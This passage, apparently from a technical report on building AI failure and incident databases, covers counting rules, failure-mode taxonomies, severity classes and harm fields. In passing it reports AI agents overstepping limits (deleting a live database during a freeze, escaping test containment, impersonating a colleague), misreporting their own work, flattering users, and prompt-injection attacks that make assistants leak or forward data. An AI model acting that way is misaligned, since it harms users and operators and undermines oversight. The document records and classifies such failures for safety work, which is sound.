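Without the last two rows, a system that refers everything to a person would have a perfect record. Pan and colleagues' rule that a justified referral is a success therefore needs a limit. The required function should specify which requests the system must handle by itself, and the schema should include a count of all referrals, including justified ones.

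Pan and colleagues go further and treat a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. This standard is harder to apply because, as they warn, a model's written reasoning may be an explanation after the fact. A coder who finds a mistake in it therefore cannot be sure that the mistake affected the answer. A forbidden tool call is easier to identify because it normally leaves a line in the log. A workable rule might count bad reasoning as a failure only where the explanation is part of the product, as in legal advice, or where the reasoning led the system to act.

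The conduct field depends on the instructions the system was given, so the record should preserve them word for word. An agent that opens a file nobody told it to leave alone may not have broken a rule, and METR believes that the prompts around a model and the exact wording of a task can influence how often it cheats. The counting rules also need a version number. If the shop decides in June that an unjustified referral is a failure, its figures for May and July are no longer comparable.

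### Near misses and demonstrations

Databases of AI incidents differ on whether to include events that harmed nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Laws mostly use narrower categories of their own.

OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, is broader and includes both alleged harm and alleged near harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, also accepts potential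 harm. However, the AIAAIC definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues requires a sudden event that becomes public and involves a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read literally, this definition excludes a near miss that a company keeps private and a hiring system that ranks women slightly too low for years.

"Near harm" could cover almost any error, so Atherton and McGregor apply the term only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An example is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

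The result depends on what counts as part of the system. An employee who reads every chatbot answer before it goes out is a built-in safeguard, but one who happens to hear about the sixty days during a phone call is independent of the system. The table applies the three definitions to the shop's chatbot, and several entries are debatable.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
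| Customer loses his refund | Incident | Incident, if this is harm to property | Only if it becomes public |
| Employee happens to correct him in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Doubtful, even if public |
| Nobody acts on the false answer | Usually an issue or product error | Hazard at most | Probably outside |
| Researcher tricks a test copy into promising refunds | Issue | Hazard | Probably outside |

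The AI Incident Database uses "issue" for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Its original rules had no category for reports of such harms, so the reports accumulated in the review queue for two years after the launch, until its maintainers proposed a second tier for them (Lam, 2022). In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) attribute the backlog to a definition of "incident" that they call "eventy".

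Coders often cannot tell whether harm occurred, even when the definition is clear. In one set of codes on the AI Incident Database website, 41 of 100 incidents are coded "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown". An analyst who treated the unknown cases as "no harm" would calculate that 41% of incidents caused harm, while one who left them out would calculate 73%.

A failure database does not require harm, so it can include all of these events and record each one's outcome in a field with values such as "harm occurred", "outside intervention prevented harm", "built-in safeguard prevented harm", "nobody relied on the output" and "unknown". A second field should record whether the event happened in operation or in a test. Failure rates should exclude test events, as ISO's equipment data do, but testers still need their own records.

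The fields for whether an event was a test and whether harm occurred have to be independent, because a test can do real damage. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used open network connections to affect real systems. Such an event belongs under both "test" and "harm occurred".

### One event, several reports

A single failure often generates several news reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, an average of between four and five per incident. Two of the reports concern a warehouse in New Jersey where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reports that 54 Amazon workers were treated and the other that 24 went to hospital, so someone counting headlines might record two accidents instead of one.

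Editors match new reports to incidents by hand, which is slow and can be inconsistent. Russo and colleagues tested software that ranks existing incidents by how close they are in meaning to a new report. Comparing full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average, which is one more reason to keep the original text. The software only suggests matches, so editors still need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same event.

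The database treats a later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event as another report. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. These count as one incident. A separate event with the same system and similar causes and harms is a *variant* of the first. Lam explains that the database introduced variants because some machine learning systems produce many incidents. If a second customer lost a refund through the shop's chatbot, that event would be a variant. If the system behind one of two events is unknown, the editors are usually safer linking the events as "related", since they cannot show that both involved the same system.

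A campaign, such as a coordinated fraud, can be one incident, but a single event within it can also have its own record if its date, victim or consequence is useful on its own. The separate record helps people find that event, but anyone who adds up the records will count it twice. A database intended for statistics should therefore mark which records contain others.

### The Agent Incident Registry

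*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, gives detailed rules for counting incidents involving AI agents. It catalogues public disclosures from 2022 onwards, including attacks, accidents and weaknesses demonstrated by researchers. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Every record has a link and a verbatim quotation. These show that a source made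 the claim, but not that every detail is true.

The main rules for merging and splitting are short:

- Several reports of one event make one record.
- A campaign makes one record, however many files, downloads or victims it involves.
- A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it make two records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of real harm.
- A record keeps its number permanently. After a merger, the retired number points to the surviving record.

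Suppose a researcher reports in March that a hidden instruction in an email can make an AI office assistant forward files. Five newspapers cover the discovery. In June, criminals use the trick against forty companies, and in September one of them sues. The registry would probably have two records, one for the vulnerability and one for the campaign. The AI Incident Database would probably have an issue and an incident, with the lawsuit as a further report. A count of victims would give forty. Kumar and colleagues warn that their percentages weight each record equally, however many people were affected.

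The registry also separates *realized harm*, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from *demonstrated capability*. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry codes this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. The title of a paper on the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit, but the registry codes it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

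How an event became public is a separate field, and it turns out to matter a great deal:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

One field cannot replace the other because there are a few exceptions. For example, one research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, so the registry codes it as realized harm.

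For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues keep only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. They exclude, for example, cases in which a person acted on a system's output, as the shop's customer did. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This doesn't mean that about a quarter of agent failures hurt somebody.

The 24% share of records with realized harm mostly reflects how the researchers found the cases. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records, and only three of them involved realized harm, compared with 78 of the other 94. If there had been half as many disclosures and demonstrations with similar results, the share would have been about 37%, with no change in how agents behaved in everyday use. One security website supplied 75 of the records, none with realized harm. Excluding it raises the share to 31%,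 and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realized harm appears in 8% of records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, but the mix of records also differs. Disclosures or demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants and 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but these data cannot show that it does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the registry has no count of the agents in use.

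The records are more useful for finding gaps in tests, which doesn't require a failure rate. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each with an attacker's instruction hidden in the data that a tool returns. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for these.

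### A counting rule for an operator's own records

A company that records its own failures has logs, so it can count them more precisely than a registry of public disclosures can. One practical rule is to open one record for each failure mode of each system and keep it open until somebody repairs the fault. The record has fields for the first and last dates, the number of failed answers or tasks, and the number of people affected. If sixty customers hear the false refund rule from one shop's chatbot, the shop has one record with a count of sixty. If an investigation finds two separate faults, the coder splits the record and notes the original record number in both new records.

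Agents need a further rule because a single task can involve hundreds of steps. If a coding agent tries four times to open a forbidden file during one task, it seems reasonable to count one failed task. Counting each attempt would make that agent look four times as unreliable as one that gave up after its first attempt, even if both failed the same number of tasks. The record should still include the number of attempts, because the agent's persistence may be the main finding for a security team.

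Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. Including counts in the record doesn't settle this, but it lets users add up the same data in different ways. For the two hundred shops, one analyst could count the records and another could count the wrong answers.

### Which system failed

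A model's name can refer to several systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Even "GPT-5.6 Sol" is ambiguous, because METR had access to both the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards.

The AI Incident Database defines a system broadly. Atherton and McGregor include interfaces, databases, human operators and organisational workflows where AI plays a meaningful role. To decide whether the AI played a part, editors consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. They then enter the product's name, if known, and a reusable class such as "chatbots", but they must not guess the developer from market share. These entries are enough for news reports, which seldom contain more detail. Kumar and colleagues include a field for the tools an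 agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. An operator that wants this information has to save it when the failure happens.

ISO's equipment levels run from the industry down to the part. An AI system needs levels of its own, and changes at some of them should create a new system:

| Level | Entry for the shop's chatbot | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Supplier's name for the family | New system |
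| Model | The particular model within the family | New system |
| Model version | Dated release or checkpoint | New configuration |
| Prompt | Version 14 of the standing instructions | New configuration |
| Tools and documents | Order lookup; policy pages as of 3 May | New configuration |
| Permissions | May read orders, may not pay refunds | New system if they allow a new kind of action |
| Deployment | Customer service on this shop's website | New system |

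The table assumes two identifiers, one for the system and one for its exact configuration. Pan and colleagues argue that measured results support a claim only for the exact configuration in use, and that any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow requires documenting the change and retesting whatever it affects. If every such change created a new system, a shop that edited its chatbot's prompt each week would never collect more than a week of data on any system. But if the shop treated all versions as one system with no record of the configuration, it would combine failures from versions that may have little in common. With two identifiers, an analyst can pool the configurations or compare them.

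The exact line between one system and the next is a matter of convention, but there are reasons to draw it here. A different model can change every answer at once. Giving a system authority to pay refunds makes new failures possible, such as paying the wrong person. A new deployment brings different users and documents. The convention is weakest for prompts, since a short edit can sometimes change behaviour as much as a new model does. A prompt edit should therefore create a new system if it changes the required function or if a retest then gives markedly different results.

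Some changes are hard to detect or to number. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the shop can record the name it requested, the time, and the version the supplier reported, or "unknown" if it reported none. An agent with memory changes a little after every conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each update that a self-evolving system retains as a versioned repair. This is practical when the update changes the model itself, but when it changes stored notes, it could create a new configuration several times an hour. Saving a copy of the memory with each failure record would be simpler.

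The boundary also matters when two organisations record the same event. The shop would record a failure of its chatbot, and the model's supplier might record a failure of the model. Both records are legitimate, but a database that included both would count the event twice unless each record gave the other's record number.

Finally, a system can begin to fail without changing. The shop replaced its returns policy in the spring, but the chatbot kept the same model, prompt and documents. If the old limit was sixty days, the chatbot's answer became false when the policy changed, even though the configuration number stayed the same. The failure record therefore has to identify which version of the policy the coder used to judge the answer.

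## Writing the list of failure modes and severity classes

Coders often have to choose a failure mode before anyone has investigated the cause. Many published lists of AI failures come from researchers who had already diagnosed their cases, so coders can't choose some of the entries without a diagnosis.

### Four tests of a list

A coder should be able to choose a failure mode without knowing the cause. "States a false return period" meets this requirement, but "retrieves an outdated page" doesn't, because somebody has to read the search log first. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) defines each mode by a name, a description and an evidence pattern. One of its modes is "premature reasoning truncation", in which an agent stops a chain of steps before reaching an answer. If nobody can write an entry's evidence pattern without mentioning the cause, the entry is probably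 a cause rather than a failure mode.

All the modes on a list should also describe the same level of the system. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a car-industry example of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which engineers work out in advance how each part could fail. The part is the commutation system in the motor that raises a car window, and its failure mode is that it intermittently connects the wrong coils. The cause is one level down, where the body of the brush card bends, and the effect is one level up, where the motor turns too slowly and with too little torque. If one list contained all three descriptions, three coders could record the same failure under three different modes.

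Each failure mode needs a written rule that distinguishes it from the modes most like it. For example, a coder might choose "false statement" only if a named source contradicts the statement, and "unsupported statement" if no source confirms or contradicts it.

Finally, the list needs an "other" entry for when the coder knows what the system did but nothing else on the list fits, and an "unknown" entry for when the evidence doesn't show what the system did. If coders often choose "other", the list probably lacks an entry, but if they often choose "unknown", the operator needs better logs.

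### Three published lists

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. Level 1 covers technical components, such as the model or the search step. Level 2 covers the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks, with failures such as skipped checks and endless retries. Level 3 covers conduct, such as acting without authorisation, and level 4 covers networks of agents and their governance. A separate table lists twelve failure modes, each with its level, typical causes, detection signals and controls.

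MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) covers systems in which several language-model agents divide a task and exchange messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from seven such systems and more than 200 tasks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They used six human annotators, who agreed well by the team's own measure. The fourteen failure modes fall into three groups: specification problems, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result.

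Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, identified 23 failure modes from 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. They took 97 incidents from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting components, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or require a call to the engineer on duty. They excluded external failures, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's design had made them worse.

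These rules make it possible to sort incidents by origin, but they exclude every failure that nobody explained. The company reports also came from only a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly concern two software kits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Retrieval failures make up 25.3% of the reports Paul and Nandy collected, but this figure doesn't measure how often retrieval fails in use.

Another reason for caution is that one of their examples cannot be right as stated. A confidence threshold passes from a Python program to a TypeScript program and back, and changes from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. A strict equality check then fails and 23% of the results disappear. Both languages normally store these numbers in the same 64-bit format, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷ and round to the same stored value, so the check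 would have passed. Comparing the values as text might explain the lost results, but then the paper gives the wrong root cause. This is one incident out of 150, but the whole taxonomy depends on root causes of this kind, and Paul and Nandy evidently did not check this one.

### Causes among the modes

"Distribution drift" is the clearest example of a cause listed as a failure mode. It means that the inputs a system receives in use have moved away from those its developers trained or tested it on. Pan and colleagues call drift a failure mechanism in their table of levels and a failure mode in their table of modes, but only the first label fits, because drift can occur without a failure. For example, customers may start asking a chatbot about a new product, and it may answer them all correctly. If it answers them wrongly, the failure that people observe is the wrong answer. Pan and colleagues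 list errors on test cases with known answers as one detection signal for drift, and these errors are closer to a failure mode than drift is.

All three lists contain a mixture:

| Entry | List | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution or concept drift | Pan and colleagues | A change that may lead to failures |
| Agent traps | Pan and colleagues | An attack hidden in the agent's surroundings |
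| Miscalibration | Pan and colleagues | A pattern across many answers |
| Unsafe actions | Pan and colleagues | A failure mode |
| Loss of conversation history | MAST | A mechanism |
| No or incomplete verification | MAST | A missing safeguard |
| Premature termination | MAST | A failure mode |
| Index drift, stale embeddings | Paul and Nandy | A mechanism |
| Hallucination under noisy context | Paul and Nandy | A failure mode joined to a mechanism |
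| Output format regression | Paul and Nandy | A failure mode |

Miscalibration is a special case because nobody can see it in a single answer. A system is miscalibrated if its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A coder can record that the chatbot was certain and wrong, but an analyst needs many records to tell whether this happens too often.

Somebody reading the agents' messages can see most of MAST's failure modes, such as no agent having checked the code, just as a technician who opens a pump can see a worn seal. But the missing check is a failure mode only if the record is about the part of the system that does the checking. If the record is about the whole team of agents, the failure mode is that the team delivered code that doesn't work. Cemri and colleagues themselves warn that similar behaviour on the surface can have different root causes.

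It is easy to list a cause as a failure mode. Another list, in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), sorts failure modes by where they appear in an agent's run: in its reasoning, control flow or actions. One of these modes, "insufficient context", is defined as a cause, namely missing information that "causes reasoning and decision errors". Failure modes and causes can be kept apart, as in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which classifies fault types, symptoms and root causes separately.

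### Overlaps and gaps

An incident can belong to several of Pan and colleagues' levels at once. In their example from a cybersecurity test, an agent finds a route out of its test environment (level 1), continues past the boundary (level 2) and affects real systems without authorisation (level 3), and the event exposes weak oversight of the test (level 4). At least six of the twelve modes span more than one level. Pan and colleagues intend the levels as complementary views of a failure, which may be quite useful to an investigator. A coder who has to choose one level needs a further rule, such as recording the highest level at which the failure had an effect.

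Paul and Nandy's rule is to classify a failure by the component boundary where it began. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, the program that turns text into numbers so that a search can compare meanings. Customers' queries still used the old model, so queries and documents no longer matched. For nine days the system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents, until a user complained. Under the rule, this failure is index drift. On the day of the complaint, though, a coder would have seen only bad answers and might well have chosen "hallucination under noisy context", or guessed.

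MAST allows several failure modes per run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) applied its labels to 95 failed runs and used an average of 2.9 per run. A language model chose the labels and no human checked them, so the exact figure is uncertain. Allowing several labels loses less information than forcing a choice of one, but the total number of labels can't then be used as the number of failures.

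Different users can also give the same mode different meanings. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that anchored on a midpoint when they had to reach a consensus. The paper reports no clean match for this behavior in MAST and classifies it under the closest mode, 2.4, which it describes as "state desynchronization". In MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding. Merging data from the two papers would combine different events under one number.

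No list covers every failure mode, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that theirs, MAST, does. *LOGOS* (2025) used language models to derive categories from text and found several with no counterpart in MAST, including overconfident false assertions and wrong assumptions about external software. Some of these might be causes rather than failures, but an overconfident false assertion is a common failure and easy to observe.

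Wang and colleagues found a larger gap by searching the raw logs of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs by one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent and ended that agent's work. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. They blamed an agent because a list whose entries all describe agents has no correct entry for a rejection by the provider's filter.

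An "other" entry for failures that fit no listed mode would have helped here, but none of the three lists has one. The rows named "other" in Paul and Nandy's table group eight less common modes, which account for 24 of the 150 incidents. None of the lists has an "unknown" entry either. Paul and Nandy didn't need one because they included only incidents with a documented cause, but an operator who records every failure will often need one.

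### An illustrative list

The list below is for assistants that answer questions and can take actions, such as the shop's chatbot, which is authorized to pay refunds. Each failure mode describes the whole deployed system, including the software around the model. Coders sometimes have to look at a log, but only to see what the system did.

| Failure mode | Choose it when | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|
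| No response | The user receives nothing within the stated time | Part of the result arrived: task not done |
| Unusable output | The recipient cannot read or process the output | Readable but wrong: false statement |
| Unneeded refusal | The system declines or refers a request that it should handle itself | It tried and gave up: task not done |
| Task not done | The system stops before delivering what the user asked for, and doesn't claim to have finished | It claims to have finished: false report of own work |
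| False statement | The output contradicts a named source that was valid on that date | The statement is about the system's own work: false report of own work |
| Unsupported statement | The operator requires a source, and the coder finds none for or against | A source contradicts it: false statement |
| False report of own work | The system claims a step or result that the log or a test contradicts | It admits that it did not finish: task not done |
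| Wrong action | The system takes a permitted kind of action on the wrong object or with wrong details | A rule forbids the action: forbidden action |
| Forbidden action | An action breaks a written rule or exceeds a permission, even if the result is right | The breach is only in what it writes: forbidden content |
| Forbidden content | The output contains something that a written rule excludes, such as another customer's data | No rule excludes it, but it is false: false statement |
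| Does not stop | The system continues after finishing, or until an outside limit ends the run | It stopped by itself: task not done |
| Other | The coder can describe the failure, but no rule above fits | The coder adds a description |
| Unknown | The evidence does not show what the system did | The coder revises the entry if a log turns up |

Two of the failure modes come from a survey of agent developers in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. The developers described agents that report success even though the code they generated fails to compile, and agents that keep calling other services after solving the task.

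The old refund rule is a "false statement" under this list because it contradicts the policy in force. Any answer from the mismatched search index that a valid source contradicts is also a false statement, on the first day as well as the ninth, and the coder can add the cause once somebody finds it. If the answer printed after the content filter intervened was wrong, it is a false statement too, and the coder can record it without first identifying the agent at fault.

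Wang and colleagues describe a harder case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account is a "forbidden action" because it exceeded the agent's authority. Sending the question to the wrong person is a "wrong action". The 81 turns count as "does not stop" if an outside limit ended the run, and as "task not done" if the agent gave up.

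This case has three modes because three different things went wrong. Under the counting rule for an operator's own records, each mode gets its own record, and the coder links the records so that an analyst counting failed tasks can count the three as one. The decision rules apply instead when two names seem to fit the same behaviour. They are a first draft, and a trial with real cases would almost certainly change some of them.

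### Lists by function and lists by technology

The illustrative list names no technology, so it is likely to last but is also rather coarse. Whether the durability justifies the coarseness depends on how fast the technology changes and what else the record contains.

Lists tied to a technology can become outdated within a few years. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now classify most incidents as "other". The same applies to any taxonomy with technical categories, including GMF, one of those the AI Incident Database uses. MAST may already be partly out of date, although it dates only from 2025. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of its modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) depend on the agents sharing one process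 and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That seems more convincing for the first two than for repetition, since an agent working alone can also repeat itself. Paul and Nandy's largest category would also shrink if systems read the whole document collection instead of searching it.

Revising the list solves this problem, but figures from before and after the revision are no longer comparable. A list organized by function needs fewer revisions because its entries still apply when the technology changes. For example, customers received false statements from rule-based chatbots and will receive them from whatever follows language models.

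By contrast, *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy for the infrastructure that runs language models, sorts failures by the layer of software where they arise and by how easily people can detect them. It rejects sorting by symptom because one symptom can require very different repairs. For example, error 429, the code a server returns to report too many requests from a client, can come from a storm of retries, which the client should spread out over time, or from a leak in the server's bookkeeping, which the server has to clean up.

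Wang and colleagues provide similar evidence from MAST. They assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs and traced these to five kinds of origin: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handovers between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. In each run a check let an error through, but different runs needed different checks to catch the error, such as a check on where a claimed fact came from or a check that the agents were working on the right task.

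The DIGREL group met the same problem in reactor protection systems and expected analysts to combine both kinds of description. An AI failure record can do this by using functional modes and adding separate fields for the component and the mechanism. An analyst can then count 429 errors across several years and still separate those caused by storms from those caused by leaks. The technical fields will need revision more often, but revising them does not change the long-term counts of modes. This method gives coders more work, and they will often have to leave the mechanism open. A technical list alone may be better for a team that repairs one product and has good logs.

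A functional list can also be made more detailed without naming a technology. If half of a shop's failure records are for false statements, it can divide that mode by subject into prices, returns and delivery. It should keep "false statement" as the parent category so that the shop can still add up the new figures and compare the total with the old ones.

### Severity as loss of function

ISO's classes of critical, degraded and incipient failure describe what a unit can still do, and they need one adjustment for AI. A pump that has seized stays seized. A chatbot that misstates a rule may state it correctly a minute later to a customer who words the question differently. The class should therefore describe how the system performs a function over repeated attempts in the same configuration:

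- *Critical*: the system cannot perform a required function. For example, the chatbot is offline, or it gives the wrong return period however the customer asks.
- *Degraded*: the system performs the function only some of the time, or below the stated standard. Some customers hear the right period and others don't.
- *Incipient*: the system does everything required, but somebody has found a condition that could lead to a failure. The old policy page is in the collection, but no search has returned it yet.

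A case from Paul and Nandy fits the middle severity class. After the operators of a question-answering system rebuilt its index, the F1 score of its answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when answers leave out right content or include wrong content. Every automatic health check still passed, and nobody noticed the drop for eleven days. The failure would have been incipient if somebody had spotted the change in the index before it made any answers worse.

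A coder can choose between critical and degraded by repeating the request. Suppose the shop asks its chatbot about returns in twenty different wordings and gets a wrong answer every time. "Critical" is then a reasonable entry, though not a certain one. If the attempts are independent, the chatbot's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, since a system with that rate would fail all twenty attempts about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The schema should state how many attempts it requires and the cutoff between the two classes.

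Prohibitions are harder to grade. The shop's chatbot must not reveal other customers' data. If only one peculiar wording produces a leak, "degraded" describes the failure better than "critical", because the protection still works for most requests. The failure would be critical if anyone could get the data by asking. The harm to the customer, which may be serious in either case, goes in separate fields.

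Severity and detectability need separate fields, because failures that cause a greater loss of function are often easier to notice. For example, a crash is critical but easier to notice than an occasional false answer, which is only classed as degraded. *FailureAtlas* has no severity field, on the grounds that detectability almost entirely determines severity. This is plausible if severity means total damage, because a failure that nobody notices can do harm for longer. Paul and Nandy report that silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

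The time before detection is worth recording directly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incident reports from one agent system in everyday use, recommends recording how long a failure remained silent and who finally noticed it. For silent failures, these two fields held most of the information useful to engineers. The study covers only one system, but an operator can usually fill in both fields with little effort and without a full investigation.

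### Harm to people

Harm depends on who relied on the system and what they did next, so the same loss of function can have very different results:

| Event | Loss of function | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot is offline for an hour at night, and nobody tries to use it | Critical | None |
| It gives some customers the old return period, and one loses his refund | Degraded | Financial loss to one person |
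| A hospital's assistant sometimes misstates a dose, and one patient falls ill | Degraded | Injury to one person |
| An old policy page is in the collection, but no search has returned it | Incipient | None yet |

If one severity scale covered both chatbot outages and injuries, coders would have to decide which is worse, and different coders would decide differently.

For the harm fields, a schema can borrow from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the framework as a common basis that users can adapt. CSET defines AI harm as a case in which an entity experiences harm, or potential for harm, that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A coder therefore has to identify the AI system (in the shop's case, the chatbot), the entity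 harmed (the customer), the harm (the lost refund), and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm (the customer's reliance on the sixty days). If the customer had missed the deadline without reading the chatbot's answer, there would be no such link, but the false answer would still be a failure.

The framework then distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur. *Tangible* harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as the lost refund. *Intangible* harm cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect, as when a chatbot shows a customer's address to a stranger who never uses it. The two distinctions are independent, so a coder can record an injury that nearly happened as a tangible harm that did not occur. Categories such as financial loss and harm to physical health add detail, and each user can define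 more.

Users can adapt the framework to many purposes, but this makes comparisons between them less reliable. If two databases define financial loss differently, their counts will differ for that reason alone. The AI Incident Database uses a version of the framework, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none of its taxonomies has been applied to the whole database. The framework also does not address how the harm came about, which CSET covered later in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

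CSET's categories describe the kind of harm, but a record also needs its severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on these categories and rates every incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A language model reads the reports and assigns the ratings. One incident can count under several kinds of harm, so the totals overlap. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a user can't tell whether the harm was small, absent or not mentioned in the report. A failure record should have separate values for "none" and "unknown".

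It should also contain amounts where people know them, such as the money lost or the number of people injured, because classes hide the largest cases. Pan and colleagues estimate the risk from violations, such as unauthorised actions, as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of those that occur:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

They add that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic, which makes the average loss unstable. Suppose 999 violations cost €10 each and one costs €1 million. The average is about €1,010, and 99% of it comes from the one large loss. If a database missed that event, its average would be €10. Scoring the losses from 1 to 5 instead would not help, because the catastrophe would count only five times as much as a trivial loss.

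The tracker rates one incident at a time, so MIT warns that it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. An operator's records have the same limit. If a chatbot wastes two minutes for each of a million customers, every record correctly shows negligible harm, although together the customers lose more than 33,000 hours. The operator can calculate that total only because the records include the number of people affected.

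## Recording causes and how well they are known

An investigator could correctly name at least four root causes of the shop's false refund rule. The replaced page was still in the document collection, the search software ignored page dates, nobody had the job of removing old pages, and nobody compared the chatbot's answers with the current policy. If any one of these had been different, the chatbot would probably have given the customer the right rule.

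### Why one box fails

A form with a single box for the root cause has room for only one of the four, and which one is recorded is likely to depend on who fills in the form. The supplier of the search software may choose the old page, since the page belonged to the shop, while the shop's engineer may choose the search software. Totals of root causes across many shops would then partly reflect who filled in the forms.

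Sometimes recording a single cause would be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users too much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. An investigator who had to pick one change might blame one that was harmless by itself.

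A schema also needs a rule for where to stop tracing causes, and the number in NTNU's five questions is arbitrary. It seems better to stop at a cause that a recipient of the record can change, and to note why the investigation stopped there. The shop can stop at the unassigned job, because it can assign the job to someone.

### One failure in four schemas

Four published schemas replace the single box with several fields. GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) labels the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. MIT's causal taxonomy records who or what caused a risk, when, and whether it was intentional. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Medical device regulators have separate codes for what an investigator did, found and concluded. The table shows the shop's failure coded in each schema, assuming the investigator has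 read the log and spoken to the staff.

| Schema | Entries for the shop's chatbot | How certainty appears |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: chatbot. Technology: transformer. Failure cause: outdated documents (probably a new label) | "Known" or "potential" for each label |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Entity: AI, or human. Intent: unintentional. Timing: post-deployment | Only as "other" |
| Ezell framework | Contextual: outdated information. System: search software ignores dates. Cognitive: takes an old page as current | No grade, but a list of the logs needed |
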